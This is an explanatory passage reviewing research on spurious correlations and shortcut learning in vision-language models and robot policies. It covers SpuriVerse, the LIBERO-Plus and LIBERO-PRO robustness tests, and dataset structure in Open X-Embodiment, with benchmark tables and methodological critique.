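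Edited pictures avoid most of these complications. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, and 90.5% of landbirds on water and 99.1% on land. As with the vision-language models in the SpurLens test, the association between bird and background presumably came from ordinary images.

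CLIP's robustness may also depend on the kind of failure. *From What to How* (2025) found it more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers, but significantly worse when a class name, such as "crane", was ambiguous or when the picture contained writing.

### SpuriVerse

Newer vision-language models answer questions about pictures in ordinary language. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for natural correlations that mislead these models. One of their examples is a person holding an umbrella in the sun, which may lead a model to answer that it is raining. They built their test in four steps:

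1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o examined these errors and selected 1,717 that a misleading cue might explain. Human reviewers accepted 194 of them.
3. For each of the 194, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The right answer was the same in all twenty.
4. They kept a question if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max scored at least 30 points higher without the cue. This left 124 questions, each with a different correlation.

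They then tested 15 models on the 124 original pictures, the generated pictures with the cue, and a random sample of ordinary questions from the same sources. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
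| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original pictures. This means very little for GPT-4o, because the test consists of questions it had already got wrong. It presumably scored above zero only because its answers vary between attempts.

The other models' scores are more informative. If another model's errors were unrelated to GPT-4o's, it would score about as well on these questions as on ordinary ones. If the questions were hard for a model but it favoured no particular wrong answer, it would score near chance. Scores below chance require something that draws the models towards the same wrong answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were not used to choose the questions, so their results are good evidence of shared errors.

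A misleading cue could explain those errors, but so could incorrect answer keys. A collection of a strong model's mistakes also includes questions whose official answer is wrong, and every good model would fail those. The human reviewers probably removed most of these questions, but there were only two of them, both from the research team.

Questions can pass the check with generated pictures by luck. Suppose a model gets 60% of the pictures right with or without the cue, and each answer is independent. With ten pictures of each kind, luck alone will produce a gap of at least 30 points in the expected direction about 13% of the time. With three such models, at least one will show this gap about a third of the time. Because 64% of the questions passed, the cue probably matters in most of them, but some may have passed by luck.

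Yang and colleagues also cite the models' much better performance on ordinary questions as evidence that the cue causes the difficulty. But the ordinary questions were a random sample, not a sample of GPT-4o's errors. A fairer comparison would use the GPT-4o errors that nobody attributed to a misleading cue.

The scores therefore don't estimate how often these models fail on misleading pictures in general. The reviewers attributed only 1.7% of GPT-4o's errors to misleading cues. That figure is probably too low, because they only saw errors that GPT-4o had already selected.

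### Teaching a model to ignore the cue

When the prompt included a warning that the picture might contain misleading features and an instruction to describe them first, GPT-4o's score on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, and the smaller Qwen2.5-VL 7B's rose from 37.9% to 51.6%. So the models could correctly answer some of the questions they got wrong by default, without any new training. The warning had little effect on ordinary questions.

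Further training had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two models on some of the correlations and tested them on others, so neither could succeed by memorising particular cues.

| Further training | Llama, new correlations | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, new correlations | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original pictures | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
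| Generated pictures with the cue | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Mixture of generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on generated pictures roughly doubled both scores but lowered Llama's score on ordinary questions by 17 points and Qwen's by 14. Yang and colleagues suggest that part of the models' ordinary performance comes from shortcuts. This is plausible, because an umbrella usually does mean rain, and a model trained to avoid the obvious answer will sometimes reject a correct one.

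A flaw in the test may explain part of the gain. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) reports that more than 60% of the correct answers in SpuriVerse are option B. A model could learn to favour B during the extra training, which would raise its score on new SpuriVerse questions and lower it on ordinary ones. Always answering B would score below 80%, so this bias can't explain the whole gain. Repeating the training with shuffled options would show how much of the gain remains.

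Yang and colleagues' scores stop at the models of early 2025, so they don't show how the leading models of 2026 would do. Researchers have found similar problems in some newer small models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models including Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can report an object that isn't there because the background suggests it. In one version of the remedy, the researchers split each photograph into the object alone and the background alone, and ask whether the object is present. Training then minimises

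loss = (loss on examples to keep) + λ × (penalty for the association to forget),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model learns to keep answering "yes" to the object and to stop answering "yes" to the background. The paper reports fewer invented objects and fewer errors due to misleading cues, with overall performance the same or better in most of its tests.

### From games to robots

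Among systems that act, the comparison of six Atari algorithms had mixed results, since IMPALA handled some edits that made the others fail. Researchers could test a general-purpose model the same way, by having it play a familiar game such as Breakout with the paddle at its usual height and then with the paddle raised. Unfamiliar games, such as those in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, test whether a player can work out new rules. They can't show how much a small change lowers performance, because there is no familiar version to compare against.

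A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks apart from tiny changes in where the objects start. A model could therefore score highly by memorising movements, much as an agent could in Atari games.

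In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models that had learned the standard tasks, changing one aspect of the scene at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks that six of the models completed.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 25.3 |
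| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 72.3 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 70.3 | 67.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 | 80.0 |

All ten models lost at least 44 points when the arm started in a new pose, so this weakness is not limited to one design. Losses from moving the main camera varied more. A second camera on the robot's wrist may be one reason, since its position on the arm stays the same when the main camera moves. The version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera lost 37 points, and the version without one lost 79. Both versions lost less than 5 points with new backgrounds, the classic problem for image classifiers.

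Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues describe as modest were not small. They moved the camera to as much as twice its original distance, or 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. The robot's task stays the same, but the policy needs a new mapping from positions in the image to movements of the arm. A person operating the robot remotely might also need some practice, but the study has no human scores for comparison.

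When Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, the results were consistently worse than the separate effects would predict if the changes acted independently. For example, if a model completes 90% of tasks normally and 60% after either of two changes, each change removes a third of its successes, so it should complete 40% with both.

### Do the robots follow instructions?

Rewording the instruction did comparatively little damage to OpenVLA-OFT, which could mean that the model interprets language well or that it hardly uses the instruction. To test this, Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, and the success rate barely changed on one group of tasks, which involve picking up a particular object. When the instruction instead named a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce rather than the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot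 still tended to go for the original object.

The second test is more convincing because the task was possible and had a clear right answer. In training, the scene alone predicted which object to pick up, so the policy could succeed without using the instruction. Similarly, the agents in CoinRun could earn the reward without looking for the coin.

Fei and colleagues go further in their abstract, claiming that models tend to ignore instructions completely. Their results don't support this for every model. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA's score by 50 points and π0's by 33, which would be very unlikely if these models ignored the words. A blank instruction did lower OpenVLA-OFT's performance on tasks with many steps.

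Zhou and colleagues report similar behaviour. When they replaced the salad dressing with a can of soup and asked a robot to put the dressing in a basket, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the robot grasped at the empty space. It also carried out the usual task when the instruction was "xxx". These results are harder to interpret because there was no right answer. Nobody had trained the robot to refuse a request, and doing the usual task is a reasonable response to nonsense.

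In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with moved objects, the correct behaviour is clear. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place (the simulator's units are probably metres). A newer model, π0.5, still had some success up to about 0.4 units. In one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did.

The two benchmarks can produce very different scores for the same model. π0 scored 70.4% on LIBERO-Plus when objects were added or moved, but zero in that LIBERO-PRO test. The LIBERO-Plus score combines results for extra objects, which π0 handled fairly well, with results for moved targets, which it didn't. Calling π0 robust to changes in layout would therefore be misleading.

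### How robot datasets create shortcuts

These simulated tasks use small training sets, but Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that more data can fail to help if it has the wrong structure. They examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Each laboratory's recordings tend to show a few tasks in a few settings, and they look very different from those of other laboratories. A policy can therefore use the look of a laboratory to predict the task.

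In one demonstration, researchers told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three tried to pick up a Coke can instead. That task appears in only one laboratory's data.

Xing and colleagues model this with two sets of recordings that share no tasks and no camera viewpoints. Within each set, the viewpoint doesn't predict the task. They measure the link between viewpoint and task on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other), and find

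link = 4 ÷ (*C* + 4).

Here *C* is the total variety within the sets, in bits. If each set has one viewpoint and one task, *C* is 0 and the link is 1. If each set has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, viewpoint and task each add 2 bits per set, so *C* is 8 and the link falls to 1/3.

Even then, the viewpoint identifies which set a scene belongs to, which rules out half the tasks. Extra variety makes this shortcut less useful for choosing the exact task, but removing it requires the two sets to overlap.

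Experiments in LIBERO supported the account. More variety within the sets, or smaller differences between them, generally reduced reliance on the viewpoint. But when Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving every task its own, each viewpoint identified a single task, and one policy's success on new combinations fell to zero.

They also tested π0 on a real robot arm. In the first training set, one camera viewpoint always appeared with one object and a second viewpoint with another. They then swapped the pairings and counted how often the robot succeeded. A human judge scored from 0 to 1 how far the robot followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

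| Training data | Reliance on viewpoint | Success on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| One object per viewpoint | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, recorded from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| Plus generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object helped even though each of the original two still appeared from only one viewpoint. Because the third appeared from both viewpoints, the viewpoint alone no longer determined the task. It also added new demonstrations, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. The experiment was small, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified which shortcuts policies learn from the full collection or shown that their remedies work at that scale.

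### Robot policies in 2026

Fei and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the robot started in a new pose. The same software generated the training and test scenes, so these results show that the policy can learn to handle these changes, but not whether it could handle kinds of change that were absent from its training.

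The standard LIBERO-Plus test is stricter. As *DIVA* (2026) describes it, a policy trains only on the original demonstrations and then attempts each of 10,030 altered tasks once. Two policies from 2026 did considerably better than OpenVLA-OFT had. One is ABot-M0, evaluated in *RoboSeed* (2026). The other, from *ΔWAM* (2026), combines action with a model of how the scene will change.

| Policy | Unchanged tasks | All altered tasks | Camera moved | New starting pose |
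|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 97.1% | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% |
| ABot-M0 (2026) | 96.8% | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| ΔWAM (2026) | 98.2% | 87.8% | 60.9% | 96.2% |

All three are almost equally good at the original tasks, so ordinary scores don't indicate which one handles changes best. ΔWAM nearly eliminated the problem with starting poses, which had affected every model in the 2025 comparison. However, its success rate still fell by more than a third when the camera moved, and its best competitor on that test scored 14.9 points higher.

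Part of the camera problem may come from how a policy represents its movements. Many policies use directions fixed to the room, so the same grasp can require very different numbers depending on where the object and arm are. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) instead uses a policy that selects a local frame of reference based on its visual input. This policy completed 69.7% of tasks with a moved camera and 66.0% with a new starting pose, and it improved most on these two changes.

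A model can score well overall and still have a severe weakness. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranked fourth overall of fourteen on LIBERO-Plus, but completed only 9.8% of tasks when the camera moved, a drop of 78.8 points.
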